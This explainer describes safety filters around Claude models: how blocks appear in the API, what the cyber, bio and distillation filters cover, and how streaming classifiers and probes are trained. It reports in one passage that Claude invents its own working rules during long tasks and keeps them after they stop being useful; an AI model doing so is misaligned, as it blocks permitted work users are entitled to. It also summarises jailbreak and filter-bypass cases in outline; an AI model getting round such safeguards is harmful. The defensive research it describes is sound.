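# Narrow safety filters on AI outputs: what they block, how often they err, and whether they reassess the task

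## What is a safety filter, and how does it differ from a model's own refusal?

A safety filter is a separate automated system, usually a smaller dedicated model, that runs beside a large language model and can stop a request before the model answers it, or stop the answer. Technical papers mostly call it a "classifier" or a "guard". Developers use filters because training a model to decline dangerous requests does not work every time, and in a few subjects (chiefly biological and chemical weapons and offensive cyber work) they consider the remaining failures too harmful. The best documented filters are those used with Claude, the family of models that the American company Anthropic makes. Much of what outsiders know about filters therefore comes from Anthropic itself.

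When a filter blocks a request to Claude, the server still returns HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows developers a sample reply in which the list that should hold the answer is empty and the count of output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) is zero. The "stop_reason" field reads "refusal" instead of "end_turn", the value used when Claude finishes normally. The sample also gives a category, "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation saying that the request could enable cyber harm. Other categories exist, and some blocks have none. A filter can also block a response after Claude has started writing, which leaves the developer with a partial answer that Anthropic advises discarding.

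The word "refusal" is a little misleading here, because a filter stopped the response, not Claude. Anthropic also trains Claude to turn down some requests itself, and when it does, it writes an ordinary reply that may give a reason or offer help with part of the task. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. Filter blocks carry the "refusal" stop reason, model refusals are standard text, and input that fails validation or copyright checks produces an error with a code in the 400s. Software that checks only the stop reason will presumably treat a model refusal as a finished answer, while software that checks only for errors will miss a filter block. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* is inconsistent about the term, first describing "refusal" as Claude declining to respond and later attributing it to safety classifiers.

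A user can respond to a model's refusal by arguing or adding context. After a safety filter block, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the filter, because otherwise the refusals will continue, or to send the request to another model.

Users often cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself is limiting an answer. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (November 2026) reported complaints that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, denied any sabotage and gave two causes. For the first days after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had run hidden restrictions on some questions about language-model research, which could change Claude's answers without notice. It withdrew them on 10 June and said it would use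 visible blocks instead. Arbus attributed other complaints to over-caution in the model, saying that Claude makes up working rules for itself during a long task and keeps them after they have stopped being useful. As an interim remedy, he suggested asking Claude to review those rules and drop the outdated ones, which a user cannot ask a filter to do.

### Where a filter sits and what it reads

The earliest point at which a filter can act is the request. Filtering there can stop the exchange before the model uses any compute on an answer, but the decision has to be made before there is an answer to check.

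A filter can also wait until the response is finished, so that it can check the full text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the well-known open filters in this group, including Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. But chat products show text as the model writes it, so the user may have read the whole answer before the filter finishes checking it.

A streaming filter scores the response as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Some streaming filters check after every token. The one Yu and colleagues built checks after every sentence and holds each sentence in a buffer until it passes, so the reader sees the text one sentence late.

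Their notation makes the differences exact. Call the user's query x and the response y, with a length of T tokens. At a checkpoint t the filter estimates a probability, and it blocks if

p(unsafe | x, y₁ … yₜ) ≥ η

where η is the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. A filter on the finished response has a single checkpoint, at t = T. A filter that checks every token has T of them.

An output-only filter leaves x out of the formula and reads only the response. An exchange filter includes x, so it reads the response together with the conversation before it. The difference matters whenever the meaning of an answer depends on the question. For example, "Yes, but use twice as much" may be advice about soup or about something harmful, and a filter can't tell which without seeing the question.

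Designers choose separately when a filter reads and what it reads, and working systems combine these choices differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which paired a filter on the request with a streaming filter that read only the response. The request filter was there partly to catch prompts that would make the response unintelligible on its own, because the output filter could not handle them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which uses an exchange filter. This filter scores the prompt alone, then scores the growing response in batches of tokens, using the whole conversation as context. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight filters, which anyone can download and run. It has one version that judges a complete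 text with the dialogue as context and another that scores a response token by token.

A streaming filter has to judge unfinished text. A filter built for finished responses can do this badly, because half of a harmless answer can look alarming. Yu and colleagues ran both versions of Qwen3Guard on unfinished text. On their own benchmark, the version for complete text flagged 45.39% of safe responses at some point, against 12.59% for the token-by-token version. The token-by-token version raised fewer false alarms on all five of their test sets, even though they criticize token-level checks as prone to false alarms. However, it was slower to catch the harmful responses.

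The serving software also has to act on the filter's decision. In the bug-bounty test of the first version of Anthropic's filter, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens reach participants after the filter had flagged a response. One report looked like a complete break of the system until Sharma and colleagues traced it to that error.

### Two ways to be wrong

Filters like Anthropic's learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules define which content is allowed and which is restricted. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the first version, gives recipes for mustard as allowed and recipes for mustard gas as restricted. A filter errs when it departs from these rules, either by blocking allowed content (a false positive) or by letting restricted content through (a false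 negative).

The table below sorts some subjects from the sample chemistry rules in Sharma and colleagues, the cyber uses listed in an Anthropic post on Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic's developer documentation. The rules determine each subject's row, but the column is only illustrative because a text on any of these subjects could score above or below the threshold.

| | The filter lets it through | The filter blocks it |
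|---|---|---|
| **The rules allow it** | *Correct pass:* high-school chemistry; common medications; installing security patches | *False positive:* debugging ordinary code; reading server logs after an intrusion; beneficial life-science work |
| **The rules restrict it** | *False negative:* purifying a restricted chemical; developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) | *Correct block:* ransomware; scaling up production of a restricted chemical; penetration testing (a mock attack on a system to find its weaknesses) |

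Blocking penetration testing counts as correct under Fable 5's rules, which restrict it, even though firms pay for this work every day. A count of false positives based on those rules will therefore exclude cases where the filter blocks a hired tester.

Lowering the threshold blocks more restricted content, but also more allowed content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same approach for biology, where some very likely benign content is also blocked. Anthropic counts blocks inside the margin as false positives even though it planned for them, and concedes that users experience them as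 a model refusing reasonable requests.

### The other layers

Anthropic describes filters as one of four layers around Fable 5. The others are access controls, the model's safety training, and offline monitoring, meaning later analysis of stored traffic.

Access controls determine who may use a model before they send a prompt. A filter that reads text cannot do this, because a hired tester and a criminal can send the same sentence. Anthropic says legitimate and harmful high-risk cyber work differ in who does it and under what authority. It expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. By November 2026, the company was selling two products based on this distinction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share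 one underlying model. The general public gets Fable, with stricter filters for cyber and biology tasks, and organisations can apply for Mythos through verification programmes in those two fields. An identity check cannot control what a verified customer then does with the model.

Safety training applies to far more subjects than a filter does, and it lets the model answer the harmless part of a question. It also stays with the model wherever it is used, whereas a separate filter protects only where the operator runs it. But training alone did poorly against deliberate attacks in Anthropic's test of the first filters. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get a model past its safeguards, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic, the model's developer, reports that the model alone blocked 14% of them and that the model with filters blocked over 95%. The set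 included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of how often Claude refused a plain dangerous request.

A filter adds a second check to the model's own refusals. It can block text that the model did not refuse to write, and the developer can replace it with a better filter without retraining the model. Anthropic needed to do this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls, and on 12 June Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the new filter also blocks more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

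Only later review can cover many conversations at once. In 2025 Anthropic outlined how to use it to spot users who repeatedly trigger the filters, investigate them, and update the filter if they have found a way past it. Such review cannot recall an answer that has already been sent, and it needs stored conversations, which some customers do not want to hand over. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that Fable 5 launched with compulsory data retention. Anthropic has since relaxed this requirement. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a scheme that keeps the data in cloud storage under the customer's sole control, and until the scheme is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Those customers presumably leave little stored traffic to review, so the filters matter more for them.

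### Where the filters came from

Safety filters predate the concern about weapons. Yu and colleagues trace them from small text classifiers, adapted from language encoders such as BERT, to large language models fine-tuned as guards, such as the Llama Guard series, which began in 2023. Many of these filters moderate broadly, and Qwen3Guard still does, with categories ranging from violence and self-harm to copyright. Anthropic's January 2025 paper focused on a few subjects in depth. Its prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a later version that needed less compute had rules only for chemical weapons. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported that attackers could exploit the separation between the request filter and the output-only filter, and they replaced both with an exchange filter. To save compute, they first screen exchanges with a much lighter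 classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text, and run the exchange filter only on suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the combination as ready for production. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, describes the upgraded system as the one in current use, after a rollout earlier in 2026.

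## What do the filters block?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the system would pass such requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The scope has changed several times since, so any statement about what the filters block needs a date and a model name. Anthropic published a long list of cyber uses in July, stopped blocking most everyday health questions in August, and began to allow searches for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1 in September. It released the newest version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

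### The five refusal categories

Developers who reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) usually get a category with each block. Anthropic defines five.

| Category | The request could … | Does the customer pay for a block that comes before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | No |
| bio | enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
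| frontier_llm | help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply | Yes |
| general_harms | fall under some other part of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

The last column gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic trusts each filter. Anthropic charges for some blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but only in the categories where its false positive rates were lowest in September 2026, which do not include cyber.

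Only "cyber" and "bio" match the attacks and weapons that filters are best known for blocking. The definition of "frontier_llm" refers to commercial terms, and critics dispute whether such a restriction belongs among safety measures. In practice, the category covers less than its definition suggests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives three examples: infrastructure for training a model across many machines, the design of machine-learning chips, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The hidden restrictions that Anthropic withdrew in June covered these same subjects. Anthropic revised Fable 5's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model, to clarify that the safeguards on this work no longer differ in kind from the others.

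The "reasoning_extraction" filter is a defence against distillation. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that illicit distillation happens at industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company therefore has both a commercial and a safety reason to stop it. Ordinary software can also trigger the filter, for example when a developer asks Claude to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer. This instruction may be in a tool description that the end user never sees. Anthropic advises such developers to ask instead for a short explanation or a summary of the evidence, which the filter allows.

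Anthropic says least about "general_harms". Its help pages for Fable and Opus users describe the other four subjects but not this one, and there is no list of examples to compare a blocked request with. The filters are narrower than general content moderation, but they can block slightly more than the published subjects cover.

### The four classes of cyber work

The word "cyber" covers activities ranging from installing updates to writing ransomware. In July 2026, after restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic sorted 35 groups of these activities into four classes, from most to least dangerous. The list describes what Anthropic intends the filter to do, and the company says the list may change.

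The most dangerous class is prohibited use, which includes ransomware, malware development and sabotage of power or water systems. The filter should block all of it. Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as ways of evading security software, but prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

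The next class, high-risk dual use, covers work that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, such as penetration testing, exploit development and security assessments of industrial control systems. Fable 5's filter should block this class too, so an ordinary user will notice no difference from prohibited use. The distinction should matter mainly for customers Anthropic has verified.

Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, dark-web research and testing encryption protocols. Anthropic does not consider this class very worrying and expects many of these requests to pass, but says it blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of the safety margin. This class is the hardest for users to plan around because even if they find an activity on the list, they don't know whether a particular request will go through.

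The filter should not block benign uses such as debugging, patch management and incident response (investigating and containing an attack). Anthropic regards any block of such use as a probable false positive.

Some of the boundaries separate activities that look very similar. For example, reverse-engineering malware (taking it apart to learn how it works) is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Both kinds of conversation contain malicious code and detailed questions about what it does. The difference is whether the user wants to understand the program or make it work better.

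Early use also suggested that the filters blocked more than their description implied. Around Fable 5's launch, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. A few weeks later, Anthropic listed incident response as benign. One expert's early testing is little evidence of how common such blocks were, but it is a reason to read the July classes as a description of how the filters are meant to work, which may differ from what they do in practice.

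Anthropic lists several related activities that the cyber filter does not cover: cheating in games, web scraping, captcha solving, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. Separate filters block some of these and Anthropic considers others harmless, but it does not say which. The cyber filter also does not cover getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), because Anthropic publishes those prompts.

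### Why finding a flaw and exploiting it differ

Anthropic's July rules allow much of the work of finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) but block writing exploits. These are consecutive steps in an attack, so the reason for a filter to treat them differently is not obvious.

Anthropic doesn't block every search for software flaws, because defenders have to find a flaw in their own code before they can fix it. The company cites a long-held view among security researchers that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and says the US government has taken the same position for years. Attackers do benefit from some of these findings, since they can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw. Anthropic therefore blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so a person who finds a flaw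 with Claude's help must build any exploit without it.

Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding. Uplift is the help a model gives a wrongdoer beyond what other tools already give. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better for Fable to find it too, so that someone can fix it. If only Fable can find it, the search counts as high-risk dual use and the filter should block it.

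This exception is hard to apply. A request to check a program for flaws reads the same whether the program contains an obvious mistake or one that only a few experts could spot. Uplift also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. If a model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, it would have helped attackers a great deal, but a model that finds it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. A filter that follows the uplift rule would need new training examples whenever rival models improved.

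The exploit rule has no matching exception, and the incident that took Fable 5 offline in June shows the effect. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon researchers' report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate the exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By Anthropic's own results, then, neither finding the flaws nor writing the demonstration gave an attacker anything new. Under the July classes, however, finding those flaws would be low-risk dual use, while writing the demonstration would be high-risk. Penetration testers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and Anthropic itself counts exploit development as part of a security professional's ordinary work, although one can defend a flat rule on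 the grounds that it is easier to enforce and that defenders need exploits less often.

The filters on later models have different limits. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can scan source code for vulnerabilities, but that scanning binaries (compiled programs without human-readable source) may trigger a fallback. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says that this model, like Opus 5, will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, but that its safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's.

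This test is easier for a filter to apply, because the conversation shows what kind of code is involved but not how rare a flaw is. The test may also give a rough indication of whether the user is authorized, since the owner of a commercial program usually has its source code and an attacker usually does not. It can't indicate this for open-source software, because anyone can download the code. The test also appears to give up part of the July aim, since a very obscure flaw in source code now seems to be within the permitted scope.

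### The boundary in biology

Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic updated the biology filter on 6 August 2026, first in its own apps and on its own platform. The next day, it announced that the filter now lets through far more everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result means, what might explain a symptom, or how some part of biology works. The company also says that healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Fable's help page also lists drug design. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

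Anthropic's filters broadly allow explanations of biology but block help with biological research, because beneficial and harmful research often involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A filter could allow the drug project and stop a poisoner only by assessing intent, and Anthropic says that sophisticated wrongdoers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

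Unlike cyber, biology has no low-risk dual-use class. The filter is generally supposed to block any biology request that Anthropic considers dual use, although the wording on the help page is only "a large fraction" of such requests. The published boundary is also much vaguer than the one for cyber, with a few named fields instead of 35 entries. For example, a doctor's question about how a poison affects a patient falls under both clinical medicine and toxicology, and it is unclear from the published examples which field determines whether the filter should block it.

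There is even less detail about what the filters block in chemistry. Anthropic's first filters focused on chemical weapons, but the API has no chemistry category. Blocked chemistry requests presumably appear under "bio", because Anthropic groups them with biology and life sciences requests and sends them all to the same fallback model.

### How the scope differs by model

Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and subject, according to what the model can do. The table below shows what happens in Anthropic's own apps when a filter acts, if the user has left automatic switching on. It draws on Anthropic's help pages for Opus and Fable, its developer documentation, its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Help Net Security's report on that model.

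| Model | Offensive cyber work | Biology and chemistry | Developing frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 | No filter | Outright block |
| Opus 5.5 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Dual-use biology requests: fallback to Opus 5 | A small set of tasks: fallback to Opus 5 | Outright block |
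| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | A large fraction of dual-use requests: fallback to Opus 5 | A narrow set of tasks: fallback to an Opus model | Fallback according to the help page; no recommended fallback according to the developer documentation |
| Fable 5.2 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Most biology research: fallback to Opus 5 | No filter named on the product page; Anthropic limited some of these skills in training | Protections against distillation; no published fallback |

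If a virologist asked Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 the same research question, Opus 5 might well answer it, under safeguards like those on the older Opus 4.8. The filters on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would probably send the question to Opus 5, so the user can still get an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. At least on the Opus models, the filter stops requests to extract the model's reasoning instead of sending them to another model.

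The entries for Fable 5.2 come from less detailed sources, but they suggest that the scope of its cyber filters has moved closer to that of the Opus models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, describes the cyber safeguards as similar to those on Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. That drop could come from narrower rules, fewer mistakes under the same rules, or both. For AI development, Anthropic instead limited the model's progress during training in skills such as optimising code for AI chips. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas. This limit is part of the model itself, so it doesn't block requests or send them to a fallback.

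Anthropic's apps notify the user when a fallback happens and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the filter may act again if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. API customers must set up fallbacks themselves. Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also have filters, but Anthropic does not say which subjects are filtered on each one.

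### What other developers' filters cover

Open-weight filters usually cover far more subjects. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter whose constitution has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Of these policies, 29 concern harmful content, and the filter's subjects include weapons, malware, self-harm, drugs and extremism. The other 17 describe ordinary requests, so that the filter also learns what normal traffic looks like.

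HaloGuard covers many more subjects than Fable's filters do, but its designers want it to block less within a subject. Lenin and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless answers often share a topic and vocabulary, and that they differ in how specific and usable the instructions are. An answer that explains how investigators examine a suspicious fire should pass, even if the user had asked how to commit arson. They also consider a nurse's question about overdose thresholds legitimate. Anthropic's filters cover few subjects but are meant to block widely within them, and Anthropic describes these safeguards as "intentionally broad" on its help page for Fable. Both descriptions concern design, and either filter may behave differently in use.

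OpenAI and Google have released open-weight filters too. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard has no fixed scope, because it applies a policy that the operator writes and supplies when running it. Lenin and colleagues group Google's ShieldGemma with the tools that brought general content moderation to more families of models. Both are made for other people's applications, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI filters around its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, or what Google filters around Gemini. Anthropic's benchmark table for Fable 5.2 uses GPT-6 Astra for most comparisons but a model called GPT-6 Cyber for a cybersecurity test, which is a small clue that OpenAI also keeps a separate version for cybersecurity work.

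Filters also differ in whose text they cover. HaloGuard 2.0 judges the model's response, with the user's prompt as context. It does not cover retrieved documents or the model's tool use unless their text appears in that response. Anthropic's checks on Opus and Fable also cover everything the model reads, including web search results, stored memory and attached files. A Fable user can therefore lose access to the stronger model because of a passage in a document someone else wrote.

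## How does a filter decide when to stop a response?

A language model generates examples from the constitution, and the filter learns from them to score text by how likely it is to be harmful. The response is stopped when the scores meet a fixed rule, which is sometimes more complicated than a single threshold. Scoring is difficult for a streaming filter because it must score unfinished text, but a training example usually has only one label for the whole exchange.

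### From written rules to training examples

The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published restricts conversations about acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemical agents, and about getting around export controls and supplier checks. The much longer list of permitted content includes ordinary chemistry, from fireworks to wastewater treatment, and ordinary requests from other fields. Some of these use the restricted list's vocabulary in harmless settings, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production or developing release systems for a computer program. A filter that had only learned to react to words like "purify" or "scale up" would wrongly flag these examples.

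The permitted list also has a column of plainly harmful topics unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, phishing and ransomware. The filter is trained to let these through and leave them to the model's own refusals or to other filters, so it is working as designed when it passes a request for a fake ID.

Sharma and colleagues generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to assist but not to refuse. It wrote requests across the categories of the constitution, then harmful and harmless responses to each request. Another model removed any refusals. Software then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak styles, and a separate process prompted a model to invent new attacks. The training set also included harmless conversations, which Anthropic collected from contractors, not users.

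The quality and quantity of the training examples both matter. Sharma and colleagues found that leftover refusals and off-topic replies can make the filter worse, and that poor attack examples may do the same, although they say they did not test all of this advice in controlled experiments. In their tests of scale, the filter generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate when they used a larger base model, more training data or more kinds of rewording.

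Lenin and colleagues built the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0 in a similar way, with 478,532 responses organised by HaloGuard's constitution. They used several models to write the responses so that the filter would not learn to recognise one model's style. A refusal counts as safe however bad the request, while a response that begins by refusing but then gives the instructions counts as unsafe.

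Two of their failed experiments show how easily a filter can learn the wrong patterns from such data. In one, they relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding similar unsafe responses. This halved the false positive rate, but the filter also caught 17 percentage points less of the harmful content, apparently because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, they paired safe and unsafe responses but used different models to write the two sides. The filter did very well on their own test pairs but gained only 0.16 points on public benchmarks. They suspect it had partly learned which model wrote which text. In the final data, every safe response is paired with an unsafe one that the same model wrote for the same prompt, in similar words and at similar length.

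### The trouble with an unfinished response

Suppose two responses open with the same three paragraphs on the history of a pesticide. One then explains safe storage, and the other explains a restricted synthesis. The training data labels the first exchange harmless and the second harmful. Each label applies at every position in its exchange, so the shared paragraphs are labeled harmless in one and harmful in the other.

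The usual training objective, binary cross-entropy, handles this badly. Write h for the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and p for the filter's score. The penalty at one position is

−h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p)

If a share q of the exchanges with this opening turn out harmful, the average penalty is lowest when p equals q. With one harmful exchange and one harmless one, the filter learns to give 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it breaks the rules. This is the correct probability that the exchange will turn out harmful, but it is useless for deciding when to stop, because a threshold of 0.5 would cut off the harmless response along with the harmful one.

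Streaming also gives a filter many more chances to be wrong. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on building streaming filters without token-level labels, compares filters by counting a response as unsafe if the filter flags it at any point. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-token response is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Real scores on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a filter with a very low error rate per token can still interrupt many harmless answers.

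Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this in Anthropic's first streaming filter by training it on the highest score so far in the response, which they call the cumulative maximum. This matches how the filter works in use, since a stopped response cannot restart. An early spike in a harmless response also counts as an error at every later position, so the filter learns to raise its score only when it is confident about the whole response. However, this method corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. They therefore started with each token's own score and gradually shifted to the cumulative maximum over the first three quarters of training.

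### The linear probe: smoother scores and a different penalty

In Anthropic's later system, the light classifier that picks out suspicious exchanges for a full check is a linear probe. As the model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal activations at every layer. Cunningham and colleagues joined the lists from all layers into one, written ψₜ for token t, and computed

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b  and  pₜ = σ(zₜ)

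W holds one learned weight for each activation and b is a learned constant, so zₜ is a weighted sum that can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts zₜ into a probability of harm, which is above one half when zₜ is positive. The activations at token t reflect the prompt and everything written so far, so the probe is also an exchange filter.

Their first change was to average the raw scores over 16 tokens:

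z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the scores over a 16-token window suppresses isolated spikes. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +6, the high-scoring token alone would give a probability of 0.998, enough to stop the response under almost any threshold. The average score is −3.375, which gives a probability of about 0.03. Averaging also delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −4 to +4 when the text turns harmful and stays there, the averaged probability does not rise above 0.5 until the ninth harmful token. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average in which older tokens gradually count for less, so that the server has to store only one number per response.

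The other change was to the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues kept the label for the whole exchange but stopped counting every position equally:

loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(h, σ(z̄ₜ)),  where  wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from above. The softmax function produces the weights wₜ and gives nearly all the weight to the positions with the highest scores. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly it favors those positions.

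In an invented example with three positions, the averaged scores are −4, −4 and +3, so the probe flags only the third position. The table gives the penalty for this behaviour.

| | All positions count equally | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange is harmful, so the alarm is right | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| The exchange is harmless, so the alarm is wrong | 1.03 | 3.04 |

With equal weights, the probe is penalized more for correctly scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless than for raising a false alarm in a harmless one, because the "harmful" label covers the whole exchange, including its harmless opening. Softmax weights reverse this. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm gets nearly the full weight. Cunningham and colleagues justify penalizing false alarms heavily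 because a single flag blocks everything after it.

They tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe did worst with neither change, better with either one, and best with both. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. Softmax weighting also beat the cumulative maximum, including the gradual version from Anthropic's first filter. They show these comparisons mostly in charts, but they state in the text that about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from all layers. Using fewer layers always raised this rate.

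These tests measure missed attacks, although the argument for both changes is about false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set each version's threshold so that the probe blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A version that raises fewer false alarms can therefore use a lower threshold without exceeding 0.1%, and so catch more attacks. The tests support their explanation only for everyday conversation, and they found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers they compared it with.

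The softmax penalty also does little to encourage early detection. A probe can score well on a harmful exchange by being confident somewhere in it, even if that is well after the harm began. The test doesn't penalize late detection either, since it counts an attack as blocked if the probe fires at any point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

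### Labels that begin where the harm begins

HaloGuard 2.0 removes the conflict from the labels instead. Lenin and colleagues mark each unsafe training response with its onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes it unsafe. Tokens before the onset get the label 0, and the rest get 1. In the pesticide example, the three shared paragraphs would get the label 0 in both exchanges, so the penalty is lowest when the filter scores them near zero.

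In responses that start safely and then turn harmful, they also give extra weight to the tokens around the onset of harm, which carry most of the information about when the filter should fire. Any token within 16 positions of the onset has five times the normal weight in the first round of training and three times in the second.

The method depends on finding the onset, which is not always clear. For the first training set, Lenin and colleagues had a model quote the first unsafe passage, and software located the quotation in the response. If two judges disagreed, the researchers left the response out of the training penalty. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a more elaborate procedure. Several language models continue an unsafe response from each point in it, and the version of Qwen3Guard for complete text judges the results. If at least 85% of the continuations are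 unsafe or controversial, the point becomes a candidate. But models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, so another model judges the text up to that point, with instructions not to guess what follows. The onset is the first token that both checks flag.

Accurate labels for where harm begins are little help if it nearly always begins immediately. In HaloGuard's first training set, only 2.2% of the unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harm, because a model that is willing to comply tends to start answering right away. A filter can do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Lenin and colleagues therefore made a corrective set of 106,043 responses, in which about half of the unsafe responses open with safe text, such as a caveat or an overview. They generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly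 where the harm began.

They trained a copy of the first filter on the corrective set, then averaged the weights of the two models. They measured results by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught. The original filter scored 72.8, and the released average scores 83.6. The averaging was essential, since in an early round the corrected copy alone scored 69.1 and a filter trained from scratch on both sets together scored 70.7, both below the original.

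But averaging also undoes some of what the model learned from the corrective data. In a comparison from an earlier round, the equal average scored 47.6% on what Lenin and colleagues call onset recall, a measure of how well the filter detects harm that starts partway through a response. The corrected copy alone scored 72.6%, but its F1 on whole responses was lower, at 76.3 against 81.0 for the average. Lenin and colleagues chose the average and advise operators who care most about early stops to use a model closer to the corrected copy.

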